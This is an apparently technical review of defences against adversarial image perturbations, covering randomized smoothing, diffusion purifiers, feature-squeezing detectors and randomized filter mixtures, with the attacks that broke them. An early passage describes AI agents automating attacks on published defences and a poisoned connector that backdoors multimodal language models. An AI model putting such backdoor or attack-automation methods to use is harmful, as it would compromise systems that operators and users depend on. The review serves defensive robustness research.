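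The computation required is a weaker barrier. With ten draws per step, a thousand steps of the attack by Sitawarin and colleagues takes 10,000 gradient computations per image. That could discourage an attacker who wants to alter millions of uploads, but it is unlikely to discourage one with a single valuable target.

Skill used to be a stronger barrier, because someone had to study each defence and write an attack for it. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested this claim with AI agents in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025). They collected 51 working implementations of defences from 46 research papers, gave each agent the code and 1,000 images, and counted a defence as broken if the agent's perturbations cut its accuracy to less than half. They also included 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises.

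The best agent on the research code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences, or about 21%. An agent running on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 teaching versions, or 75%. Attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

The agents attacked each defence in four stages. On the research code, the best agent got 31 defences to run in the required form, made 22 of them differentiable, built a working one-step attack on 13 and completed an iterative attack on 11. Half of its 40 failures came at the first stage. Some of these reflected real complications in the defences, such as elaborate input processing, but old software also caused problems. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version, so their failure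 isn't evidence that those defences are secure.

These results date from March 2025, and AI agents have become much better at programming since then, so the results are best treated as a lower limit on what an attacker without specialist knowledge can now automate. An operator who publishes the code of a defence, or uses a well-known one, should expect attackers to be able to adapt to it soon.

Attacks on multimodal models, which combine language with images or sound, have already adapted in this way. Optimising through JPEG restored much of the success of PRAC, the attack on shopping agents described earlier. An attacker may also know a system because they supplied part of it. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies developers who download a connector, the small component that translates image or sound features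 into a form the language model can read. The attacker publishes a connector trained to trigger a chosen response whenever its output falls in a particular region. They then perturb images or recordings offline, without access to the finished system, until the connector's output falls in that region. On two of the models tested, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time for most combinations of input types.

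This attack depends on a poisoned component, so it isn't an ordinary adversarial perturbation, but it shows how far an attacker can prepare for preprocessing. Wang and colleagues trained the connector on cropped, flipped, recoloured and blurred copies of one example to make the response more reliable. They report that existing defences couldn't neutralise the attack without making the model substantially less useful.

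## Strong noise followed by a vote or a denoiser

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 can confuse a query attacker, but it does little against an attacker who has the model's weights. Noise of 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, can hide a faint perturbation, but it also makes most images unrecognisable to an ordinary classifier. Randomized smoothing therefore trains the classifier on noisy images and takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of each input. Diffusion purification instead removes the noise with a generative model, so the classifier needs no retraining.

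### A vote with a guaranteed radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. For an input x, g returns the class that f gives most often to x plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Suppose f gives the leading class to at least a share p_A of the noisy copies, and gives no other class to more than a share p_B. Then no perturbation with an L2 length below

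R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change g's answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. In practice Cohen and colleagues set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With noise of 0.5 and a leading class that gets at least 90% of the votes, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof uses the worst-case classifier. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among classifiers that assign 90% of the original cloud to the leading class, the one that loses the most from this shift has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, 1.28σ from the cloud's centre. The leading class keeps its majority until the centre reaches that boundary. No real network can do worse, so the guarantee holds for any network and against any attacker, including one who knows the defence. The vote shares alone can't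 guarantee a larger radius, because for any longer perturbation some classifier with the same shares would change its answer.

If f is linear, smoothing doesn't change any of its answers, and the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. This agrees with the linear model from the first section, in which noise does nothing against the attacker's shift. A vote can make a classifier more robust only if the classifier's boundary is irregular.

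The guarantee covers every point within R of the image the operator receives. If the attacker's perturbation is shorter than R, the original image is one of those points, so g would have given it the same label, though that label may still be wrong. An operator can therefore certify an incoming image without knowing its true label, which PatchCleanser does not aim to do.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They pick the class the network predicts most often on 100 noisy copies, then use 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. Even if the network predicts that class for all 100,000 copies, the bound stays slightly below 1, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. The table gives their results on ImageNet, with accuracies in per cent.

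| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | L2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 0.5 | 49 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 1.0 | 37 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 2.0 | 19 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 3.0 | 12 |

The third row seems wrong, because noise of 0.5 can't certify a radius above about 1.9 with this many samples. The 19% probably comes from noise of 1.0, which gives a clean accuracy of 44%. A perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel value across its full range, or 1,000 values by eight levels each.

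Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card from 2018, and one CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds. Classifying an ImageNet image without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies and noise of 0.25, and accuracy was 65%. The procedure abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause an abstention by moving an image to where two classes nearly tie, even inside the certified radius. The operator then gets a refusal instead of a wrong answer and needs another way to handle those images.

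### Noise for each norm budget

Researchers have proved which noise in randomized smoothing suits which attack budget, whereas later experiments often contradict the rules of thumb for matching simple filters to attacks. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) shows that uniform noise suits an L1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, Σ|δᵢ|.

Suppose the noise on each value is spread evenly between −λ and λ. The noisy copies then fill a cube with sides of length 2λ, and a perturbation slides the cube. Sliding it by δᵢ along one side moves a share |δᵢ|/2λ of the cube outside its old position, so the whole perturbation moves at most a share Σ|δᵢ|/2λ. The leading class can't lose more votes than that, so it keeps its majority as long as

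Σ|δᵢ| < 2λ · (p_A − ½)

Yang and colleagues also give L1 radii for Gaussian and Laplace noise. The next table lists the radii from their formulas for the three kinds of noise, each with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Votes for the leading class | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 99% | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.38 |

Uniform noise certifies the largest radius when the vote is close, and Laplace noise does when the vote is nearly unanimous. This is consistent with a theorem by Yang and colleagues that cube-shaped noise is best only for images the smoothed classifier barely gets right. In their experiments, uniform noise still did best at every radius when they chose the best strength for each kind of noise. The figures are certified accuracies in per cent.

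| L1 radius | ImageNet, Laplace | ImageNet, uniform | CIFAR-10, Laplace | CIFAR-10, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48 | 55 | 61 | 70 |
| 1.0 | 40 | 49 | 39 | 59 |
| 2.0 | 26 | 42 | 16 | 43 |
| 4.0 | 14 | 25 | 3 | 18 |

Training the networks to give steadier answers under noise raised the last row for uniform noise to 39% on ImageNet and 28% on CIFAR-10.

For an L2 budget, the best noise is equally likely to point in any direction, as Gaussian noise is. Yang and colleagues tried several other distributions with this property, and none did better than the Gaussian.

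For an L0 budget, the best-known method hides pixels instead of adding noise. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019) proposes keeping a few random pixels, blanking the rest, and taking a vote over the classifier's predictions on many such copies. If the attacker changed only a few pixels, most copies won't contain any changed pixels.

Suppose the attacker changes 25 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image and the defence keeps 25 random pixels in each copy. About 54% of the copies contain no altered pixel. The votes from the other 46% could all change, so the leading class needs more than 96% of the votes on the clean image to be sure of keeping its majority. If the defence keeps 50 pixels, 72% of the copies contain an altered pixel, and even a unanimous vote on the clean image can't guarantee that the class keeps its majority.

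*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) reports results that fit this calculation. With 25 pixels kept, clean accuracy was 68.3% and the method certified 13.3% of images against any change to 25 pixels. With 50 kept, clean accuracy rose to 74.7% but certified accuracy fell to zero. The 13.3% is far below the 88% that the median filter restored under the L0 version of Carlini-Wagner, but it holds against every attack within that 25-pixel limit. Masks do better when the altered pixels form a single patch.

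### The limit on L-infinity

Changing all n values in an image by ε gives an L2 length of ε√n, so an L2 radius R guarantees an L-infinity radius of only R/√n. The radius of 0.64 from the worked example guarantees about 3/255 on a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and about 0.4/255, less than one colour level, on one of 224 by 224 pixels.

*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) collects CIFAR-10 accuracies, which fall quickly as the budget grows. Randomized smoothing certified 62.6% of images at a budget of 2/255 but only 10% at 16/255, the same as guessing among ten classes.

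Choosing a different noise can't help much. According to *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020), the largest L-infinity radius that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for several broad families of noise, and Gaussian noise is essentially the best of them. Yang and colleagues extend the limit to every distribution, as long as the certificate uses only the vote shares. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that the noise on nearly every pixel has to grow in proportion to ε√n, until it swamps the picture. To certify 8/255 with 90% of the votes, Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of about 1.4 on a CIFAR-10 image and 9.5 on an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which is nearly ten times the range from black to white.

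Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images also tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels turns a 224-pixel image into a 56-pixel one and divides the noise by four. A classifier that needs only the coarse picture could therefore tolerate four times as much noise on the larger image. Its L2 radius would be four times as large, but so would √n, so its L-infinity radius would stay the same.

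This is consistent with the proofs, because Yang and colleagues require noisy images to remain distinguishable even when the originals differ in a single pixel, and recognising a large object rarely depends on one pixel. The limit is probably more serious for tasks that depend on fine detail, such as reading small text. But even on ImageNet, clean accuracy fell to 44% at noise of 1.0, so noise of 9.5 is far too strong to use. Yang and colleagues suggest that certificates could use more information than the vote shares, but the method they cite is about 100 times slower.

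### Adding noise and removing it

Generative purifiers existed before diffusion models became common. The purifier in *Stochastic Security* repeatedly moves an image towards images that are more likely under its generative model, adding a little noise each time. With 100 steps or fewer it gave almost no protection, so the final version used 1,500. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.1% on clean images and 54.9% under a BPDA attack with EOT and a budget of 8/255.

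Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, needed far fewer steps. They trained a network to estimate the score s(x), the direction in which an image becomes more probable. During training, they added noise of strength σ to a clean image to get x̃, and adjusted the network until x̃ + σ² · s(x̃) was close to the clean image. Following the score therefore removes noise. Their first version applied the score directly to attacked images, but attackers could defeat it by estimating gradients through the whole process. Their final version first adds noise of strength 0.25, then denoises the image and averages the classifier's output over several runs.

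Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, replaced the score network's few steps with a full diffusion model. Their method, DiffPure, has three steps:

1. Mix the image x with Gaussian noise z to reach noise level t: xₜ = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · z. The factor α(t) falls from 1 at t = 0 to almost 0 at t = 1.
2. Run a pretrained diffusion model from level t back to 0. Each step removes some noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.
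3. Give the result to the unchanged classifier.

At t = 0.1, the setting used on CIFAR-10, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.17 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. That is 43 colour levels, about five times the attacker's maximum change of 8/255.

The choice of t is another case of the recovery window, except that when too much noise wipes out the object, the diffusion model generates something else in its place. Nie and colleagues prove that the statistical difference between clean and attacked images shrinks as t grows. They also prove an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the original. This bound equals the length of the perturbation plus terms that increase with t, so it is lowest with no purification. The evidence that a moderate t works best therefore comes from experiments.

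In those experiments, the best noise level t depended on the attack. Nie and colleagues used 0.1 for an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and 0.075 for an L2 budget of 0.5. The first budget allows perturbations with an L2 norm up to 3.5 times as large. Against StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels instead of changing their values, the best level was 0.15. An operator can therefore match the noise level to the expected size of the perturbation without knowing its shape.

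DiffPure's results looked impressive in 2022. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, it had 89.0% clean accuracy and 70.6% robust accuracy, compared with 65.2% robust accuracy for the best comparable adversarially trained network. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, it had 67.8% clean accuracy and 40.9% robust accuracy. DiffPure also seemed to work against different kinds of attack. Under StAdv it kept 55.0% accuracy, while a network trained against L-infinity attacks kept 4.8%.

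### How later tests lowered the figures

Nie and colleagues tested attackers who knew the defence. To compute the gradient by working backwards through dozens of denoising steps, an attacker has to store the results of every step, which took more memory than a graphics card had. The tests instead used the adjoint method, which avoids the storage by solving a second equation for the gradient.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that numerical errors made these gradients unreliable. They instead use a surrogate process, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the attacker can compute the gradient directly. The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under different attacks, all with a budget of 8/255.

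| Attack | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | 81.5 |
| PGD with EOT, adjoint gradients | 74.4 |
| AutoAttack, surrogate gradients | 63.6 |
| PGD with EOT, surrogate gradients | 46.8 |

An adversarially trained network kept 66.0% under PGD, so the improved attack reversed the ranking. The attack also changed the assessment of GDMP, a purifier that steers the denoiser to keep its output similar to the input. Steering by a measure of structural similarity raised GDMP's clean accuracy from 87.7% to 93.8% and hardly affected its accuracy under BPDA. But it lowered accuracy under PGD with surrogate gradients from 38.4% to 6.9%, probably because an output that stays close to an attacked image keeps more of the attack.

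BPDA is so weak here because it treats the purifier as if it left the image unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this is nearly true of blurring and JPEG, but diffusion purifiers make substantial structured changes even to clean images. Although BPDA broke many simple filters, it is therefore a poor test of a diffusion purifier's robustness.

Lee and Kim also designed a stronger purifier that adds and removes noise eight times, with little noise in the early rounds and more in the last two. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under attack was 55.8%, better than DiffPure but about ten points below the adversarially trained network. On ImageNet, its accuracy under attack was 42.2%, slightly above the 39.1% of the best adversarially trained network. However, the ImageNet attack ran for only 20 iterations, versus 200 on CIFAR-10.

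Other groups have since lowered DiffPure's accuracy under attack further. Nie and colleagues reported 71.3% with a larger CIFAR-10 classifier, and Lee and Kim's attack reduced this to 51.1%. *ADBM* (2024) reduced it to 45.8% with an attack that it describes as computationally demanding but worthwhile.

Random purification creates another problem when an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. Suppose an attacked image fools the classifier after 10% of purifications. A test that purifies each image once will usually record a success for the defence, but an attacker who submits the image ten times has a 65% chance of fooling the classifier at least once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that single-run tests understate this risk. They also criticise EOT because averaging gradients over all purifications can obscure the direction that would defeat the most vulnerable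 ones, so their attack concentrates on those. A majority vote over many runs removes the advantage of resubmitting an image, because the 10% of runs that fail are outvoted.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) challenges the idea that a diffusion model pulls attacked images back towards natural ones. It argues that a gradient attack through the purifier effectively targets the diffusion model, which then produces adversarial images itself. The paper's strongest attack makes broad, smooth changes and is limited by how similar the image looks to the original, not by a norm budget. In *TARO* (2026), this attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.0% for both a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model and a one-step denoiser. These results aren't directly comparable with the 46.8%, because the attack isn't confined to 8/255, but they show that a purifier can fail completely against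 changes that resemble ordinary image content.

### Denoising or randomness

If purifiers fail this way, some of their protection may come from randomness that confuses the attacker rather than from removing the perturbation. Nie and colleagues found early evidence for this when they replaced DiffPure's random denoising with a deterministic version. Clean accuracy rose slightly, to 90.8%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%.

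Lee and Kim's measurements suggest that weak gradients caused much of that gap. Using a better attack, they compared random denoising with DDIM, which can denoise without adding fresh noise. With noise up to t = 0.1, accuracy was 44.8% with random denoising and 37.2% with DDIM. At t = 0.2, the figures were 50.4% and 51.3%. Random denoising was therefore at most eight points more accurate, although both versions still began by adding random noise.

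*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) goes further and gives the attacker every random draw in advance. It concludes that purifiers rely on randomness to hide the most effective attack directions and can't really remove adversarial perturbations. The paper proposes training the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations so that it also learns to remove them.

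*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* mapped how purified outputs respond to small changes in the input and reached a less extreme conclusion. Purification rarely restored the original response, and more often suppressed small changes or turned them in a consistent direction. A purifier can therefore weaken a perturbation without recovering the clean image.

A real attacker can't know noise that the defence hasn't drawn yet, so protection from randomness may be real. Testing it properly requires EOT with accurate gradients, scored on the result of the vote. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) describes gradient checkpointing, a practical way to get complete gradients by recomputing intermediate steps instead of storing them. It also notes that PGD with EOT is a better test of diffusion purifiers than AutoAttack, but reports AutoAttack results for comparison with adversarial training.

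#### Frequency-targeted noise

Some recent purifiers try to put the noise where the perturbation is. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MANI-Pure*, found that common attacks concentrate their perturbations in high frequencies, meaning fine detail, where natural images have little energy. Their method splits an image's spectrum into bands and gives band i the weight

wᵢ = 1 / (Mᵢ^γ + ε₀),

where Mᵢ is the band's average magnitude, γ sets how strongly the weights differ and ε₀ prevents division by zero. It converts the weights into a map of the image and multiplies the noise at each pixel by the map. During denoising, a second component called FreqPure copies the magnitudes of the low frequencies from the input and takes the high frequencies from the diffusion model.

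With CLIP, a large image and text model, as the classifier, MANI-Pure had 94.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% under PGD with EOT at 8/255. These are among the highest figures for any purifier, but there are good reasons to doubt the 91.0%. The attack ran for only 10 iterations with 10 draws each, while Lee and Kim used 200 iterations with 20 draws. Huang and colleagues report 85.6% for DiffPure under their attack, compared with 46.8% in Lee and Kim's test. The classifiers differ too, so the weaker attack may not explain the whole gap. But MANI-Pure's accuracy was lower under BPDA, at 88.7%, than under PGD. BPDA uses a crude approximation of the gradients, so it shouldn't beat an attack with better gradients unless that attack is working badly.

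The noise map also seems to contribute little. FreqPure alone reached 90.2% under PGD, and adding the map raised this by less than a percentage point, or about four of the 512 test images. This may be because the formula multiplies independent noise by the map. That changes where in the image the noise is strong, but its expected energy is still equal at every frequency, so the noise isn't concentrated in fine detail. This fits what Lin and colleagues found on shopping pages, where noise placed according to the input did no better than noise at a fixed level.

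Most of the gain comes from FreqPure, which keeps the input's coarse content. This helps when perturbations are mostly fine detail. But an attacker who knows about FreqPure could use broad, smooth changes like those in DiffBreak. FreqPure would then preserve part of the attack, as GDMP's steering seems to.

### A denoiser with a certificate

Cohen and colleagues' theorem makes no assumptions about the classifier, which may even be random. An operator can therefore put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier, treat the pair as f, and take the vote over noisy copies of the input. With this method, called denoised smoothing, the certificate applies without retraining. A better denoiser increases agreement in the vote, which gives a larger certified radius. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization* (2023) notes that researchers already use diffusion models both for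 purification and to improve certified robustness.

Each level t of the diffusion model corresponds to one strength of Gaussian noise. Dividing DiffPure's mixing formula by √α(t) gives

xₜ / √α(t) = x + √((1 − α(t)) / α(t)) · z,

which is the original image plus noise of a known size. Noise of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale corresponds to t = 0.26 in DiffPure's schedule. At DiffPure's own setting of t = 0.1, the noise is 0.17. If 90% of the votes agree, that certifies an L2 radius of 0.22, or 1/255 in L-infinity on CIFAR-10. Even if 100,000 runs all agree, the guarantee extends only to 3/255. No certificate of this kind can therefore support DiffPure's results at 8/255, which depend entirely on how good the attacks were.

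Yoon and colleagues interpret their purifier as a form of randomized smoothing and say its guarantee covers any norm-bounded attack, but it does so only after converting between norms. With their noise of 0.25 and p_A of 0.9, the L-infinity guarantee on CIFAR-10 would be about 1.5/255.

The theorem also requires the operator to fix the noise level in advance. Purifiers such as MANI-Pure and SSNI set the noise level based on the image, which lets the attacker influence it, so the certificate doesn't cover them without a new theorem.

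The other obstacle is time. Lin and colleagues' four-step purifier took 1.05 seconds per run on a shopping page, and the 200-step version took 45.6 seconds. Certifying one page with 100,000 runs would take about 29 hours with the faster purifier and 53 days with the slower one. Fewer runs can still certify a page, but with a smaller radius. If the operator has already chosen the leading class from separate runs, and 20 further runs all agree with it, noise of 0.5 certifies an L2 radius of 0.27 with 99.9% confidence. Those 20 runs take 21 seconds with the faster purifier.

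## Combining defences and choosing one for each input

An operator who can't predict the attack can run several transformations and compare the results, pick one at random for each image, or try to identify the attack and pick the transformation that suits it. All three approaches work well only if the transformations have different weaknesses.

### Detecting attacks by disagreement

Xu and colleagues designed feature squeezing mainly as a detector, which rejects suspicious images instead of repairing them. The model classifies the original image and several filtered versions, and the detector computes

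score(x) = maxᵢ ‖p(x) − p(sᵢ(x))‖₁,

where p(x) is the model's list of class probabilities for image x, sᵢ is one of the filters, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. The score is 0 if filtering changes nothing and 2 if the model switches from complete confidence in one class to complete confidence in another. The detector rejects any image that scores above a threshold. Xu and colleagues took the largest difference because they expected different filters to expose different attacks, so the operator wouldn't need to know which attack was coming.

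They set the thresholds the same way as for the single filters earlier, aiming for at most 5% false alarms. The attacker didn't know about the detector.

| Images | Filters | Threshold | Successful attacks detected, % | False alarms, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit colour, 2×2 median | 0.0029 | 98.2 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit colour, 2×2 median, non-local means | 1.1402 | 84.5 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 5-bit colour, 2×2 median, non-local means | 1.2128 | 85.9 | 8.3 |

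These rates are probably a little optimistic, because Xu and colleagues tried several combinations of filters and reported the one that detected the most attacks.

Combining filters helped most on MNIST. There, 1-bit colour alone detected 90.3% of successful attacks but only about 56% of those from the L0 version of Carlini-Wagner. Adding the median filter raised detection of the L0 attacks above 90%. On CIFAR-10, the median filter alone detected 83.6%, and the two extra filters added less than a percentage point. On ImageNet, they added about four percentage points.

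If an image fools the model both before and after filtering, the predictions agree and the detector's score stays low. The detector therefore tends to miss attacks that still work after filtering. On CIFAR-10, it caught only 20.8% of successful FGSM images and 55.0% of BIM images, and the median filter was also least effective against these two attacks.

The detection rate also drops quickly when the operator can tolerate fewer false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1.28%, the CIFAR-10 detector caught 61.9% of successful attacks.

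### Fooling every filter at once

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked an earlier version of this detector. They used an optimiser to search for the shortest perturbation, following gradients through the plain model and the median filter together. Colour rounding has no useful gradient, so they restarted the search from random points and kept only images that also passed the rounding check. They succeeded on every image they tried. The table gives the average L2 length of the perturbations.

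| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| 2×2 median | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| colour rounding (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, beating the combined detector took a perturbation 23% longer than beating rounding alone. On CIFAR-10, the combined detector looks easier to beat than rounding alone, probably because the search against rounding alone missed many shorter perturbations. The detector can't really be easier to beat, because an image that evades it will almost always fool the model after rounding too.

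Xu and colleagues responded by rerunning the attack on MNIST with a different model and a threshold of 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. Untargeted attacks then succeeded on 68% of images, but on only 1% when no pixel could change by more than 0.3. That limit is unusually restrictive for attacks on digit images, because 1-bit rounding removes most changes of that size. Xu and colleagues didn't repeat the test on photographs, where rounding doesn't have this advantage.

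They also made the rounding threshold random, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.0625. With no limit on the perturbation, the attack's success rate fell from 68% to 17%. An attacker who prepared for thresholds of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together raised it to 46.5%, although many of the resulting digits were unrecognisable.

He and colleagues investigated why combining defences adds so little by joining three detectors that other groups had designed independently, rejecting an image if any of them flagged it. On CIFAR-10, this increased the length of the perturbation only from 0.11 to 0.18. Images built to evade either of the two stronger detectors also evaded the weakest more than 90% of the time, while images built to evade the weakest evaded the others only about 20% of the time. An attacker who can evade the strongest detector therefore needs little extra effort to evade all three.

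### When random selection helps

An operator who picks a filter at random for each image forces the attacker to guess which filter will be used. Xu and colleagues' MNIST results show how this can help. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that the model classified correctly when the attacker can choose between two ready-made attacks.

| Filter | Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | Carlini-Wagner L0 |
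|---|---|---|
| 1-bit colour | 100 | 0 |
| 3×3 median | 43 | 67 |

An attacker who knows that the operator always uses 1-bit colour will choose the L0 attack and reduce accuracy to 0%. An attacker who knows that the operator always uses the median filter will choose the L-infinity attack and reduce accuracy to 43%. If the operator instead uses 1-bit colour on a random 19% of images and the median filter on the rest, accuracy is 54% under either attack.

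Mixing helps here because each filter is weakest against the attack that the other handles better. If the same attack were the worst for both filters, the operator would do best to always use the filter that works better against it.

The same calculation applies when the attacker optimises through a filter but has to guess which one. In Dziedzic and Krishnan's CIFAR-10 test, colour reduction and SVD compression each left about 1% accuracy when the attacker had optimised through that filter, but 44% to 48% when the attacker had optimised through the other. Choosing randomly between them with about equal probability would leave 23% accuracy. An attacker who optimised against both at once would probably do better, and one who can resubmit an image can keep trying until the defence picks the filter they optimised through.

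Two theoretical papers support mixing in general. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that for any deterministic classifier, some randomised one has a lower worst-case error. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) shows that the attacker may need to randomise too, and that the game always has an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side can gain much by changing its strategy. Neither result implies that an operator can make a useful mixture from the few filters it has.

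### Mixtures of networks and mixtures of filters

Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, filled in a larger payoff table by experiment. Let R(d, a) be the accuracy of defence d under attack a, and λ(d) the probability of using d. They find the probabilities that solve

maximise r, subject to Σ_d λ(d) · R(d, a) ≥ r for every attack a.

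Linear programming solves this quickly even for large tables. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of about 8/255, the best single defence kept 45% accuracy under its worst attack. The mixture, in which several defences could also vote on an image, kept 63%, with 96.2% clean accuracy. Letting the system reject images with split votes raised accuracy under attack to 82.3%, but that figure counts every rejected attack as a success for the defence, and clean accuracy fell to 82.9%.

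The attackers knew all the defences, and some attacked several at once. Even so, the 63% holds only for the attacks in the table, and a new attack could lower it.

The mixture worked because, on average, only 21.6% of the adversarial images built against one defence fooled another. But the seven defences included ordinary convolutional networks, vision transformers and spiking networks, which imitate the pulses of biological neurons. Only a few transformed the input, including two versions of the Barrage of Random Transforms.

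*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* kept the classifier fixed and changed only the purifier, which is closer to an operator's choice among filters. The attacker optimised perturbations through one diffusion purifier, with a budget of 4/255, then tested them on eight other defences: a mean filter, Gaussian noise with filtering, JPEG and five other diffusion purifiers. The attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. According to the paper, switching randomly among such defences may therefore give little protection. Perturbations optimised through weak purifiers did not transfer well to the diffusion purifiers, so an attacker does best to optimise through a strong one.

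The two experiments used different attacks and budgets, so 21.6% and 80.4% can't be compared precisely. But the gap suggests that changing the network adds much more variety than changing the filter, probably because all the filters pass their output to a network with the same weaknesses.

### Shield

*SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) combines random selection with several networks. It cuts an image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and compresses each at a JPEG quality drawn at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80. Four copies of a ResNet-50 classifier, each retrained on images compressed at one of those qualities, then classify the compressed image by vote.

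The table gives the percentage of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images that the model classified correctly. The attacker had the original network but didn't know about the defence. FGSM and BIM had a budget of 4/255.

| Defence | Clean | Carlini-Wagner L2 | DeepFool | BIM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 75.6 | 10.3 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 18.4 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 74.8 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 55.2 | 45.1 |
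| JPEG, quality 50 | 72.3 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 61.5 | 50.5 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 62.4 | 55.8 |
| 3×3 median | 71.1 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 60.1 | 51.1 |
| Shield | 72.1 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 65.6 | 59.3 |

Shield and JPEG at quality 50 have nearly the same clean accuracy, but Shield does four points better against BIM and nine points better against FGSM. Random compression may not explain the difference, because the attacker computed the perturbations on the original network, which Shield replaces with retrained copies. This mismatch alone can weaken an attack.

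Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), several of whom had helped design Shield, retested it in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*. They found that the original code had also cropped every image to its centre during testing, which the attacks hadn't taken into account. The cropping contributed significantly to Shield's reported robustness, and they removed it for their own tests.

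They then attacked 1,000 images using PGD with a budget of 16/255. The attack replaced JPEG with a smooth approximation and averaged the class scores over all four networks and all four qualities. Shield's accuracy fell to 1.7%, and it classified 64.3% of images as the attacker's target, which was the class the model had ranked least likely. Random compression gave little protection because the attack could cover all four quality settings.

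Cornelius and colleagues made the four networks less alike by training them from scratch instead of retraining copies of one. The targeted attack's success rate fell to 48.9%, but accuracy was still only 2.2%. Keeping the weights secret helped more. An attacker who knew the method but had to train substitute networks never made Shield predict the chosen class, but still reduced its accuracy from 63.3% to 21.4%.

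### Randomized Squeezing

*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) adds randomness to feature squeezing. Its method, Randomized Squeezing, adds a random number between −δ and δ to every pixel value, applies one of the filters, and classifies the result once. The paper uses the same attacked images as Xu and colleagues, so its results show what the noise adds to each filter. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over all the attacks.

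| Images and filter | Attacked, no noise | Attacked, noise | Clean, no noise | Clean, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5-bit colour | 20.6 | 49.2 | 94.6 | 85.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2×2 median | 77.3 | 78.4 | 89.3 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-10, non-local means | 53.0 | 60.6 | 91.2 | 90.9 |
| ImageNet, no filter | 2.8 | 67.8 | 69.7 | 64.0 |
| ImageNet, 5-bit colour | 30.6 | 68.0 | 69.4 | 63.0 |
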